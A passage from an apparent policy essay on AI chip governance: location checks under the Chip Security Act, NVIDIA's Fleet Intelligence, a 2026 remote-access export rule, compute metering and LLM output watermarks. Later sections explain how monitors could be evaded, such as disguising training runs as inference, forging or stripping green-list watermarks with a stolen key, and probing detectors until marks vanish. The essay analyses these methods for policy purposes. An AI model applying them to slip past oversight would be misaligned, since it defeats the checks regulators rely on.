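The difference would matter whenever a chip does not respond. Its owner may have sold it to a smuggler, but the chip may also have broken, or a technician may have changed a firewall. Under the June text, Commerce must allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before a report is due. After that, an honest company might have to report a problem it could not explain. If the chip was smuggled, the report could lead to an investigation of the original buyer, though a buyer that was a shell company may have closed by then.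 The reporting clause would not stop the missing chip from working.

Both versions of the Act let the Secretary of Commerce verify the ownership and location of exported chips in whatever manner the Secretary considers appropriate, and keep a record of every covered chip's location and current end user. The 2025 bill let the Secretary demand the necessary information from licence holders, and the June text extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. CAIS Action Fund understates these powers when it says that companies would keep the location data unless there was a problem to report, and that the Act does not permit government surveillance.

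Commerce might never create the register, which would not have to be a live feed. If it did, the US government would have a record of the locations of most of the advanced AI chips that American companies had sold abroad, with the names of their users. The June text applies existing confidentiality rules for export information to the Act, which limits what officials may disclose but does not protect the register from hackers. Someone who stole the register could use it to plan attacks on data centres or choose targets for spying, but not to switch off a chip or read what it was computing.

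Foreign governments may also object. Some countries restrict the transfer of data abroad, and the June text requires Commerce to explain how its rules would work in those countries and to allow some flexibility. In that sense, the objection about competing governments that cryptographers raised against key escrow also applies here, but it is weaker than for a remote off-switch because two governments can know where a chip is without interfering with each other.

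### Does the Act forbid kill switches?

CAIS Action Fund denies that the Act requires back doors, kill switches or spyware, and says the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". The clause it cites as evidence, which concerns kill switches, is weaker than a ban.

Under the June text, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. Geofencing makes a chip stop or slow down when it is outside an approved area. The clause makes clear that Congress is not ordering Commerce to require any of these mechanisms, but it does not prohibit Commerce from requiring them.

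The distinction matters because Commerce has other sources of power, including the Act's provision on "enhancements". Within two years of the law taking effect, and every year for the next three years, the Secretary must assess whether better mechanisms are available. If the Secretary finds an enhancement appropriate, Commerce may require it on exported chips within two years of completing the assessment. If the Act became law at the end of 2026, the first such requirement could come as late as the end of 2030.

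The June text no longer requires Commerce's first assessment to cover ways of verifying a chip's workload or "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, both of which the original bill required. But Commerce must still examine "any other method" the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, which could include a kill switch. The Secretary must also prioritise reducing confidentiality and security risks, which is a reason to reject a kill switch but not a prohibition.

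Existing export law also lets Commerce attach conditions to an export licence, and the June text does not change its other enforcement powers. The directive that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026 was based on the same 2018 export statute, which Commerce read more broadly than it had before. A future Secretary might try to make a chip's export licence conditional on an off-switch, whether or not the Chip Security Act becomes law.

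A chip company could reasonably reply that the Act's basic requirement covers mechanisms that verify whether someone has diverted a chip, which a kill switch does not do. A court might also infer from the clause that Congress did not want Commerce to use this Act to impose a kill switch. That argument is good against a kill switch in the basic rule but weaker against one presented as an enhancement. The company might also struggle to get a court to hear it, because the June text carries over a section of the export statute that exempts such decisions from the usual law on judicial review.

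The Act does not require a kill switch, as its supporters say, but they are wrong that it forbids one. A real ban would be easy to draft: "The Secretary shall not require, under this or any other authority, a mechanism that allows anyone other than the owner to disable or slow a covered chip." Critics and supporters could both check the final text for similar wording.

Some lawmakers want to go further. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Act, plans to propose next year that advanced processors verify a licence before they connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). This would be a licence-based off-switch like those discussed above and would need a separate law.

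### What NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence reads

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced its own monitoring software, which it described as an optional service that customers would install themselves to monitor the health of their chips. The service became generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence, free of charge.

The service has two parts. An agent, a small program on each server, collects measurements and sends them to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The owner logs in to see them on a dashboard. According to NVIDIA (2026), in its guide to the agent, the program reads:

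- each chip's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory, errors and level of activity
- the server's use of its processor, memory, disks and network
- the installed drivers, networking equipment and containers, the packages in which data centres run software

None of this includes the model or data a customer is processing. It can still reveal something about the work, because a training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while a chatbot's traffic rises and falls with the time of day. CAIS Action Fund similarly notes that power patterns could reveal training schedules. It argues that a location check would collect much less than NVIDIA's customers already share, which is true if the check is only a ping.

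The agent is read-only, so it cannot change a server's settings or stop a chip. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also collects signed evidence about the chip's firmware. An NVIDIA service compares this evidence with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, and owners can run the check daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence does not offer this check on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. This is a significant gap because vendors in Shenzhen have openly sold smuggled H100s, and researchers have demonstrated location checks on that chip.

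The signed evidence shows that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, but it does not by itself show where the chip is. In the May description, the dashboard groups servers that the customer has enrolled in the same physical or cloud location, and this grouping seems to depend largely on what the customer enters. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service also uses communication delays to estimate location. But NVIDIA has not explained precisely how it will check locations for audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how easily a smuggler could fool the checks.

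### From option to requirement

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify which chips these companies have, and where, for Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. The company was under pressure at the time because prosecutors were investigating one of its customers in Singapore over suspected smuggling and Congress was about to question its chief executive.

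The location verification requirement may not meet the standard NVIDIA set for itself in its August 2025 post against kill switches. The company condemned controls that work without the user's knowledge and contrasted them with features that the user controls. CAIS Action Fund quotes NVIDIA's position that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

Fleet Intelligence does well on knowledge. A neocloud knows that the agent is there, can read its source code and can save a sample of the output to see what it collects. However, NVIDIA's installation guide for Ubuntu, a common server operating system, lists a required package labelled "proprietary", so the neocloud may not be able to inspect every component. Customers who rent chips from the neocloud may never learn that NVIDIA can see how heavily they use the chips, unless the neocloud tells them.

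Until 30 November, an owner could leave the tool off and still buy chips. A non-US neocloud must now accept it to do business with NVIDIA, the dominant supplier, while an American competitor need not. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive with customers in Malaysia who said his company would promise to install the tool if that helped them get approval to buy chips. Agreeing on those terms is a weaker form of consent than NVIDIA meant by "opt-in" a year earlier.

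The owner keeps practical control. Its staff install and upgrade the agent with administrator rights on their own servers, so they can also remove it or block its connection. If they do, NVIDIA will stop receiving data, but the chips they already have will keep running. NVIDIA can presumably refuse to sell them more, though TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that it has not disclosed any penalties.

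Fleet Intelligence is therefore not currently exceptional access. NVIDIA learns nothing unless the owner keeps cooperating, and no law requires the tool. Commerce could change that by accepting it as a mechanism under the Chip Security Act. An owner who removed the agent might then have to allow inspections instead or face legal trouble over the chips, which is more serious than losing a supplier. Even then, outsiders would gain a right to information but not access to the machine.

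Someone who stole NVIDIA's administrative login to the cloud service might see the location, health and activity of more than 100,000 chips. A spy who wanted to know how much AI training a rival was doing would find that more useful than the location register alone.

### The security objections

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, made the most detailed security argument against the 2025 bill. It warned that hackers who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn the location of chips in sensitive government, military and business systems. It argued that the risk would extend to the United States because manufacturers sell the same chips there.

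The June text partly addresses this objection by excluding chips in the United States from any requirement. Manufacturers might still put the same firmware on every chip to save money, but American owners could leave the function off if the design allowed it. Isolated military systems abroad could use audits or company attestations instead of pings. The objection is still strong against a central register, which would hold the locations of many owners' chips in one place.

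The Center's more serious fear is that attackers could use the location mechanism to disrupt or disable chips. Any program that accepts messages from a network can contain a flaw, and the complexity objection to key escrow applies here too. A location check needs little code, though, since the chip only has to receive a number and sign it. CAIS Action Fund replies that chips already have the necessary attestation functions and would need only a software update. This reduces the added risk, but the update could still contain mistakes. The reply also doesn't fit Fleet Intelligence well, because its agent reads many parts of the server.

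The Center concluded that American manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch on their products, because the 2025 bill required a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips. This went too far, since Commerce first had to identify such a method and find it appropriate. But the worry had a basis in the text, because Commerce would then have had to require the method. Huizenga later removed the phrase, which suggests that the criticism had some effect.

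The comparison with Clipper is the weakest part of the Center's argument. Like NVIDIA, the Center misreads the flaw that Matt Blaze found. The flaw let users hide from the government but did not expose their calls. CAIS Action Fund is right that a location check, unlike Clipper, cannot reveal what the owner is doing. It adds that Clipper required new hardware and a ping does not, but this difference matters less because software can give an outsider as much power as hardware can.

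Other objections concern whether the checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the Act in March 2026, saying its requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Trade associations also argued that the technology should be validated at global scale first, and that many data centres have no outside network connection. CAIS Action Fund answered that prototypes already run on H100s, that isolated data centres can use audits, and that testing a system worldwide requires deploying it.

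NVIDIA has since weakened the industry's position. Foster told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had privately assured him that they could comply, though they never put it in writing and NVIDIA did not confirm his account. Infobae, which reported this, also said that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found in September that signal-based checks were also the cheapest option. Two weeks after that report, NVIDIA made its own location tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds, which makes it hard to argue that location checks are impossible. But the association's doubts about scale and reliability remain. NVIDIA has published no figures on how often its tool gets a location wrong or how well it performs against someone trying to deceive it.

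The Center also noted that even with better timing, a chip's location does not show who is using it. A server in Singapore may belong to an American cloud company or to a shell company that trains models for a Chinese firm, and a ping would return the same result for both. To tell them apart, officials would need much more intrusive information than the chip's location.

### When a failed check stops the chip

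A location check becomes exceptional access in the wide sense if a law requires the chip to stop working when the check fails. Under ordinary verification, a failed check leads to a letter, an inspection or an investigation, and the owner can explain. Geofencing stops the chip before the owner has a chance to explain.

In the simplest design, the landmark server would sign a short-lived certificate after each successful check, and the chip would stop working when its latest certificate expired. This is almost the same as an off-switch that stops a chip unless it receives a fresh licence, and it is equally vulnerable to server failure and to someone copying or destroying the signing key.

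Geofencing also adds a risk that an ordinary licence does not have, because the chip's permission to run depends on network speed. If a chip in Malaysia must answer within 12 milliseconds and cable damage forces its traffic onto a route that takes 40, the chip fails the test even though it has not moved. An attacker could cause the same failure by slowing the owner's connection, without stealing a key or breaking into anything. A hospital that relied on the chip would be unable to use it because of a network fault that would otherwise have caused only a short delay.

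A government could reduce this risk by letting a chip fail its checks for weeks before it stops working, but a smuggled chip would also keep working for those weeks. On-site inspections avoid this tradeoff because an inspector can see that the chip is there, however slow the network is.

The June text lists geofencing alongside kill switches among the things the Act does not direct Commerce to require. The drafters apparently saw that a mechanism for finding a chip raises different problems from one for stopping it. The clause's weakness is again that it leaves Commerce free to try to require them.

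### When outsiders can change the agent

A location check can also give an outsider exceptional access without any geofence, if the outsider can change the checking software at will. An agent that only reads temperatures today could copy files or shut down servers after an update, if it had the necessary rights on the machine.

The owner's staff currently decide when to upgrade Fleet Intelligence. They run the upgrade with administrator rights, so a malicious version could take over the server. Before upgrading, they can compare the agent's published code with the previous version or wait to see whether others report problems. They take a similar risk whenever they install a new NVIDIA driver.

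That protection would disappear if Commerce or NVIDIA required owners to accept every update automatically. Whoever controlled the updates would then have a permanent way into the servers, and a government could order NVIDIA to use it. Anyone who stole the signing key for updates could not only falsify a chip's location but also read data, alter models or stop machines in every data centre required to run the agent. This would be closer to the telephone switches in Athens, where a routine upgrade installed the interception function that intruders later used, than to a landmark server measuring a delay.

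A rule requiring location checks could avoid this by letting owners review and postpone updates, and by denying the checking program access to customers' data and to the controls that stop the chip. Commerce could also let owners who distrust the software choose an inspection instead. The June text permits such a choice but does not guarantee it, since the Secretary may decide which mechanisms each region and company must use.

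## Metering how much computing is used, by whom and for what

Usage metering records how much computing a chip performs or a customer uses and, in stronger forms, who the customer is or what the computing is for. A location check can show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not what it is doing there. Governments are interested in metering because training a powerful AI model takes enormous amounts of computing. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training above 10²⁶ operations, until the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

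"Metering" can mean several arrangements, which tell outsiders very different amounts:

| Form | Who measures | What the record contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's totals | The company running the model | Chip-hours and estimated operations for each large job | The operator, and an authority that receives the total |
| Cloud metering | The cloud company | Each customer's identity, chips and hours | The cloud company, and officials who can demand its records |
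| Signed counters | The chip | A running count of operations, signed with the chip's key | Whoever the law or contract names |
| Workload inspection | An outsider's hardware or software | Signs of what the job is, or its code and data | Whoever controls the monitor |

### What a total reveals

A coarse meter needs very little information to notice a large training run. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum for sixteen-bit arithmetic. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes:

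10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

That is 29 days on 100,000 chips. Anyone who knows the type and number of chips and how many hours they ran can do this calculation without seeing the training data, the code or the weights.

However, the total only shows that such a run was possible. A company that spent the same month answering chatbot questions on the same chips would report the same figure. Totals are more useful for ruling a run out. Even at the H100's theoretical maximum, the run would take 28 million chip-hours, so a customer who used 5 million can't have done it on those chips.

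In the simplest form of metering, the operator adds up its own computing use and reports the total to an authority. The authority receives only that total, and the operator keeps full control of its system. The operator can refuse to report, or lie, at the risk of a penalty. Someone who broke into the authority's files would learn the size of a company's training runs, which might be useful to a competitor, but would not gain access to the company's machines.

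The authority has to trust the operator, which is a weakness. According to Ansari, the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported figures from companies, and none has an independent technical way to check them.

Even an honestly reported training total can mislead, because training is only part of what makes a model capable. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a developer can train a model less and have it do more computing each time it answers. In his example, a capability takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design and perhaps 10²⁴ in another. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 chips would finish the smaller run in about seven hours.

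### What a cloud company knows about its customers

Cloud companies already meter their customers to bill them. They record which chips a customer rented, for how long, how the chips were connected, and how much power and network capacity they used. Ansari rates this kind of metering as deployable now. But each company sees only its own machines, and developers who own their chips do not appear in anyone's billing records.

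Several proposals would also make cloud companies identify their customers, much as banks must find out who really owns an account. The company would record who owns and runs the customer and what the customer says it will use the chips for. Ansari describes a scheme by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which the company tracks each customer's chip-hours and receives a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the threshold were 69 million chip-hours and a warning came at half of it, a customer using 100,000 chips would trigger the warning after about two weeks. A customer that divided the work equally among three cloud companies would not trigger it at any of them, unless the companies compared records.

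Metering lets the cloud company learn about its customers' computing use but gives it no other power. A customer operating a model can refuse to be identified only by giving up the service. A thief who copied the records would learn who the customers were, who owned them, and how much computing each rented. That information would be valuable to a spy, but it would not give access to the customers' machines.

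The same checks are harder to apply to people who use a finished model. A customer that trains a large model usually signs a contract and stays for weeks, whereas a model in service may receive many short requests, many of them sent by other programs. Ansari cites an argument that monitoring each request affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring a training run. A record of 69 million chip-hours, for example, does not show what anyone asked a chatbot.

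### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require customer checks for many foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) targets companies, mainly Chinese ones, that cannot buy advanced American chips but can rent them in another country. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives such a company a "significant volume of computing power". The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

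The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company can't avoid the limit just by renting from several linked sites, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

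The rule therefore measures the number of chips a customer can use, not the number of operations the customer performs. At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than the leading AI developers.

Data centres must check who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide by the law firm Katten, explains that the rule also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company or provides models to it. A data centre may therefore have to ask about its customers' customers.

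National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters are expected to obtain and keep records of these checks. If a data centre can't or won't give enough information, Katten says BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the matter before shipping. The data centre can keep its customer list private, but it may then be unable to buy chips.

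The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts to serve a restricted company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the data centre had no part in the original export. Data centres that served such companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The regular reports to the government are narrower than the checks. The rule requires a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent. An exporter using that exemption must tell BIS each month who received the chips, who else will use them, and the product, quantity and date. The reports do not include any measurement of what the chips do after shipment.

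A clause on "commercial recommender systems" comes closer to requiring knowledge of what the computing is for. These systems rank or suggest products and content, as online shops do. The rule exempts data centres that provide computing to a restricted company only to run such systems. To use the exemption, the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks were made. The exemption does not cover any system that generates text, images or software, so someone has to know what the customer is running. Katten recommends written promises about use, backed by rights to audit the customer and suspend its service. A supplier that doubted such a promise might want to inspect the workload, although the rule does not require it to.

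BIS receives licence applications and reports under the rule, and can ask exporters to produce their records. Nothing in its explanation of the rule gives the government a login to a data centre, a live feed of its usage or a device inside it. BIS learns about customers through companies that can read the request and dispute it. This is not exceptional access, though the rule spreads customers' information more widely. A Malaysian data centre may have to tell an American chip supplier who its customers are, and that supplier may also do business with those customers' competitors.

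The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Congress did not pass the bill, and BIS issued the rule anyway. The rule also lets BIS tell an individual company that particular exports need a licence, a method the Commerce Secretary used against Anthropic in June.

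### Counters that the chip signs

Chips with built-in meters would cover developers who own their data centres, and would let an authority check what cloud companies report. H100s already count operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Ansari describes proposals to adapt these counters for regulators. A secure reading might work like the location check described earlier, in which the chip signs a fresh random number. Here the chip would also sign its running count of operations, and the outsider would subtract the previous count to find the usage since the last reading. This would work only if nobody could turn the count back.

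If 100,000 chips each report 10²¹ operations for a month, the total is 10²⁶ whether they trained one large model or did thousands of unrelated jobs. An outsider could narrow down the possibilities by learning which chips worked together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the links between chips, which could help verify how a cluster was configured.

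The counters in today's chips are poorly suited to metering because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari rates secure on-chip metering as still needing research and cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes.

Whoever receives the readings learns how busy the chips are but cannot stop the chips. The owner can withhold a reading, in which case the outsider knows only that it is missing. Someone who stole the chip's signing key or the manufacturer's certifying key could report falsely low totals. As with location checks, this would mainly harm whoever relies on the readings. The forward secrecy objection does not apply, because old counts can't be used to decrypt anything.

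A meter can easily be put to other uses, though. Some proposals would halt the chip when its count reached a licensed maximum, which would make the meter an off-switch. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest that chip companies could use monitoring to enforce their own terms of service. They could, for example, act against customers who link cheap gaming chips together to train AI, though this would have more to do with NVIDIA's prices than with safety.

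### What finer readings give away

How much a meter reveals about a computing job depends heavily on how often someone reads it. A monthly total reveals almost nothing, but thousands of readings a second can show the job's pattern of activity. During training, a chip repeatedly runs data through the model, calculates how to adjust the weights, and updates them. During inference, which means running a finished model, it doesn't update the weights.

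Measurements of a chip's electricity supply can distinguish AI training from inference and other work. The experiment in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a coil to measure the current drawn by a single NVIDIA H200. It collected 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier then separated the three types of work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. The weight updates made training particularly easy to recognise. The coil took 10 million readings a second, but most of the useful signal lay below about 20 kHz, so cheaper equipment might be enough.

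The experimenters also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which produced 680 more recordings. They prepared a detector for evasion in general, but not for the specific trick being tested. It caught at least 99% of the training for three of the tricks, and evidently less for the fourth.

These are strong results for one chip in a laboratory, but in a data centre even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If 3% of readings from honest chips were wrong, an inspector who took one reading from each of 10,000 chips would have 300 false alarms to investigate. Repeating the test would remove random errors, but not those caused by a legitimate program that always resembles training. The operator does not have to supply any data for the test, but someone still has to let the inspector near the power cables.

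Software can take similar readings without a coil, but the operator may be able to fake them. Very detailed software readings also add a lot of overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites a method that identifies inference jobs with 87–93% accuracy but adds 1,200–5,300% overhead. If all of that is running time, a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. The paper itself studies readings that do not slow the chip, using 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as something else. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) measures how the timing of computations and memory access shifts when a chip is busy, to find signals that might still be usable when neither the server nor the chip can be trusted.

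The same readings can reveal trade secrets. *Energon* (2025) reports that transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, drew power in recognisably different patterns on an NVIDIA A40, depending on design features such as the number of layers. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes an attack in which someone sharing a chip with the victim identifies the family and variant of the victim's model from coarse power readings. A competitor who stole detailed logs might therefore learn how an unpublished model was built. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence already collects power and activity readings, so how often and how precisely such readings are recorded matters as much as the promise that they contain no customer data.

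A power meter for the whole building reveals much less. Ansari notes that training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, but a climate simulation or a bank's financial modelling can use a similar amount. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures would show the government how large a data centre is, but not what it runs.

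### A monitor inside the machine

A monitor can also examine the job directly. It might be software on the server, or a second processor with access to all data entering and leaving the chip, as in the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees described earlier. The monitor would check the job against a list of targets, such as code typical of a large training run or data about dangerous viruses, and report any match.

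This closely resembles the client-side scanning that *Bugs in our Pockets* criticised, because an outsider's code runs inside the boundary that the operator relies on to keep its secrets. The worry about a hidden list also applies. If an official added research for a rival country's navy to the list, the operator might never find out why its computing job had attracted attention.

The comparison with Apple's scanner is weaker in one respect, because the scanner would have searched private individuals' photographs, while a large training run usually belongs to a company with engineers who can study the monitor and lawyers who can challenge it. This difference disappears if the monitor is used on a chip that answers questions from the public, because it would then read people's conversations.

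Whether a monitor's criteria need to be secret depends on what it is meant to detect. An authority can publish a rule such as "report any training run above 10²⁶ operations", since a developer gains little by knowing it. But a developer with a copy of a classifier that recognises disguised training could try different disguises until one worked. To keep the classifier from cheats, the authority would have to keep it from honest operators too.

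Whoever writes the list can learn about the operator's work. If the monitor can block jobs or accept remote updates, that party can also stop or change the operator's jobs. An operator whose chips won't run without the monitor cannot refuse it. As with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a thief with the update key might copy whatever the monitor can read, which here includes a model's weights. If a law required such a monitor, it would be exceptional access even in the narrow sense, because an outsider could read data that the operator had tried to keep encrypted. The objections about complexity and concentrated credentials apply almost unchanged. Dean Ball's charge of a mandated security vulnerability fits this form of metering, but it would be greatly exaggerated if applied to a cloud company's bill.

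### Confirming a claim without seeing the work

Supporters of closer verification reply that an outsider can confirm a claim without seeing the work behind it. One method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might use one to prove that a training run took fewer than 10²⁶ operations while keeping the code, data and weights private. Another method is a sealed verifier, such as the guarantee processor described earlier, which reads the confidential material but releases only an agreed answer. O'Gara and colleagues argue that such methods could report how much computing a developer used, and on what data, while protecting trade secrets. They also warn that careless designs could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities.

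A zero-knowledge proof of computing use is much like a total reported by the operator, but with better evidence. The operator stays in control because it produces the proof itself, and no outsider needs to put code on the machine. A law could require the proof, but an operator could still refuse and face the legal consequences. A thief who stole the proof would gain no access to the machine.

A sealed verifier is riskier because it has to read everything. Its safety depends on who built it, who can update it and which questions it may answer. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, so the parties would have to fix the questions beforehand and make sure a government with the update key could not change them later.

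Both methods check only what a developer has declared, so they can't show that it declared everything. Coarse totals can help. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours to account for in a 30-day month. If it can prove that it used 40 million to serve customers and 20 million for a declared training run, 12 million remain. At the speed assumed above, that is enough for about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the EU's threshold. The regulator could then ask about those hours without having read any of the company's data.

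Researchers are still some way from being able to meter how much computing is used, by whom and for what. Ansari places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the mechanisms he rates, and the sealed processor proposed by Petrie and colleagues is still a design. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against tampering, potentially by states, as an open problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses a narrower task, checking an operator's declared workload against the current its chips draw. Laboratory results on power show a classifier can sort a single chip's work into broad categories, but confirming a developer's account of a training run on 100,000 chips would require much more.

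## Watermarks in AI output

A watermark is a hidden mark in an AI system's output that lets someone with the right detector tell where a text, picture or recording came from. Unlike metering, which records what happens on a chip, a watermark travels with the output to everyone who receives it. Most watermarks depend on a secret key, as Clipper did, but a watermark key gives its holder much less access.

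### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each choice, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and higher scores make a token more likely. The best-known watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, changes those scores slightly. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) describes the procedure:

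1. The software combines the last few tokens with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token, and the model chooses from the adjusted scores.
4. To check a text later, a detector with the same key rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens were on it.

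If the green tokens together have a 50% chance at some point in a sentence, a bonus of 2 raises that to 88%. The bonus has little effect when the next word is almost certain. After "the United States of", a model might give "America" a 99% chance, and even if "America" is red, the bonus can't reduce this below about 93%. The watermark therefore barely distorts such predictable passages, but it is also harder to detect in them.

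The detector then asks whether the text has more green tokens than chance would produce. In the notation of *BiMark* (2025), T is the number of tokens and G the number of green ones:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

A person who writes T tokens without knowing the key will pick about γT of them from the green list by chance. The z-score is the number of green tokens above γT, divided by the typical variation around γT. For example, if 140 tokens in a 200-token text are green and γ = 0.5, chance would give about 100, with a typical variation of 7.07, so z = 40 / 7.07 ≈ 5.7. About one in 130 million unmarked texts would score that high.

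Short texts are much harder to judge. If 14 of 20 tokens are green, the share is still 70%, but z is only 1.8. Editing weakens the mark. If someone rewrites half of the 200 tokens and green tokens fall back to chance in that half, the green count drops to about 120 and z drops to 2.8.

The provider also has to choose a threshold. At z = 4, about 1 in 32,000 unmarked texts would score above it by chance, so a service that checked a million unmarked essays would wrongly flag about 30. The real number could be higher, because the formula treats tokens as independent and people repeat phrases.

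Image watermarks work on the same principle but hide the pattern in small changes to many pixels, and the detector is often a neural network trained to recognise it. Signed provenance metadata is a different technique, in which the provider attaches to the file a signed record of which system made it and when. Anyone can check the signature, and nobody can alter the record without invalidating the signature. But the record is easy to lose, since a screenshot of a picture doesn't copy it.

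### What the key is worth

The company that provides the model normally holds the watermark key. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) describes the typical arrangement, in which the provider inserts the mark and gives customers a detection toolkit if they need one. The key only lets its holder check whether a text they already have probably came from that provider's model. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that the detector doesn't need access to the model.

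If the law requires marking, the provider can't legally opt out, and users can avoid the mark only by editing the output or using another model. But the provider runs the marking software itself, so no outsider needs access to its system.

A thief who copied the key could forge and remove marks as well as detect them. Knowing which tokens are green at each step, the thief could write a threatening letter by hand with 70% green words, and the provider's detector would attribute it to the model. The thief could also take text the model wrote and swap green words for red ones until the score fell below the threshold. Anyone can weaken a mark by paraphrasing, but the thief would know which words to change and when to stop.

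The watermark key doesn't let the provider or a thief read anyone's prompts, stop the model or change how it behaves. Clipper's access field contained the key to the telephone call, whereas a watermark contains no key. Theft of the watermark key mainly harms people who rely on the mark. The provider can use a new key for new text, but it can't re-mark text it has already produced, so detection results for older text become doubtful.

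The secret key is easier to recover in some designs. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a variant with a green list that never changes, so the list itself is the secret key. Anyone who collected enough marked text could start to reconstruct the list by noting which words appeared more often than expected.

### Detectors that anyone can use

A detector that only the provider can use is of limited help to a newspaper or a voter, so laws on marking tend to favour public detection. Publishing the secret key would make detection public, but it would also let everyone forge and strip marks.

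The usual compromise is a website where people upload content to check it for a watermark, while the key stays on the provider's server. This protects against forgery fairly well but is weaker against removal, because someone can keep submitting slightly altered versions of a picture until the detector no longer finds a mark. A provider can slow this down by limiting queries. Unlike a private detector, the website also raises a privacy problem, because a journalist who wants to check a leaked recording must first send it to an AI company.

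Cryptographers have also proposed watermarks with two keys, a private one for adding the mark and a public one for detecting it. Publishing the detection key doesn't help forgers. People could check content privately on their own computers, but they could also test their attempts to remove the mark as often as they liked. Signed metadata already uses two keys, and it has never offered much protection against removal.

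If anyone can detect watermarks, attackers have little left to steal except the ability to forge them, and forgery may be the more serious danger once people trust the marks. In a statement in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), Senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's marking law, acknowledged that some methods can't yet withstand spoofing attacks or file compression. He also warned that visible labels can make people assume that anything unlabelled is authentic.

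### Marks that carry a user number

A watermark can contain a message as well as a yes or no, and the message could be the number of the account or session that produced the text. A 32-bit message is enough to give about 4.3 billion accounts a different number each.

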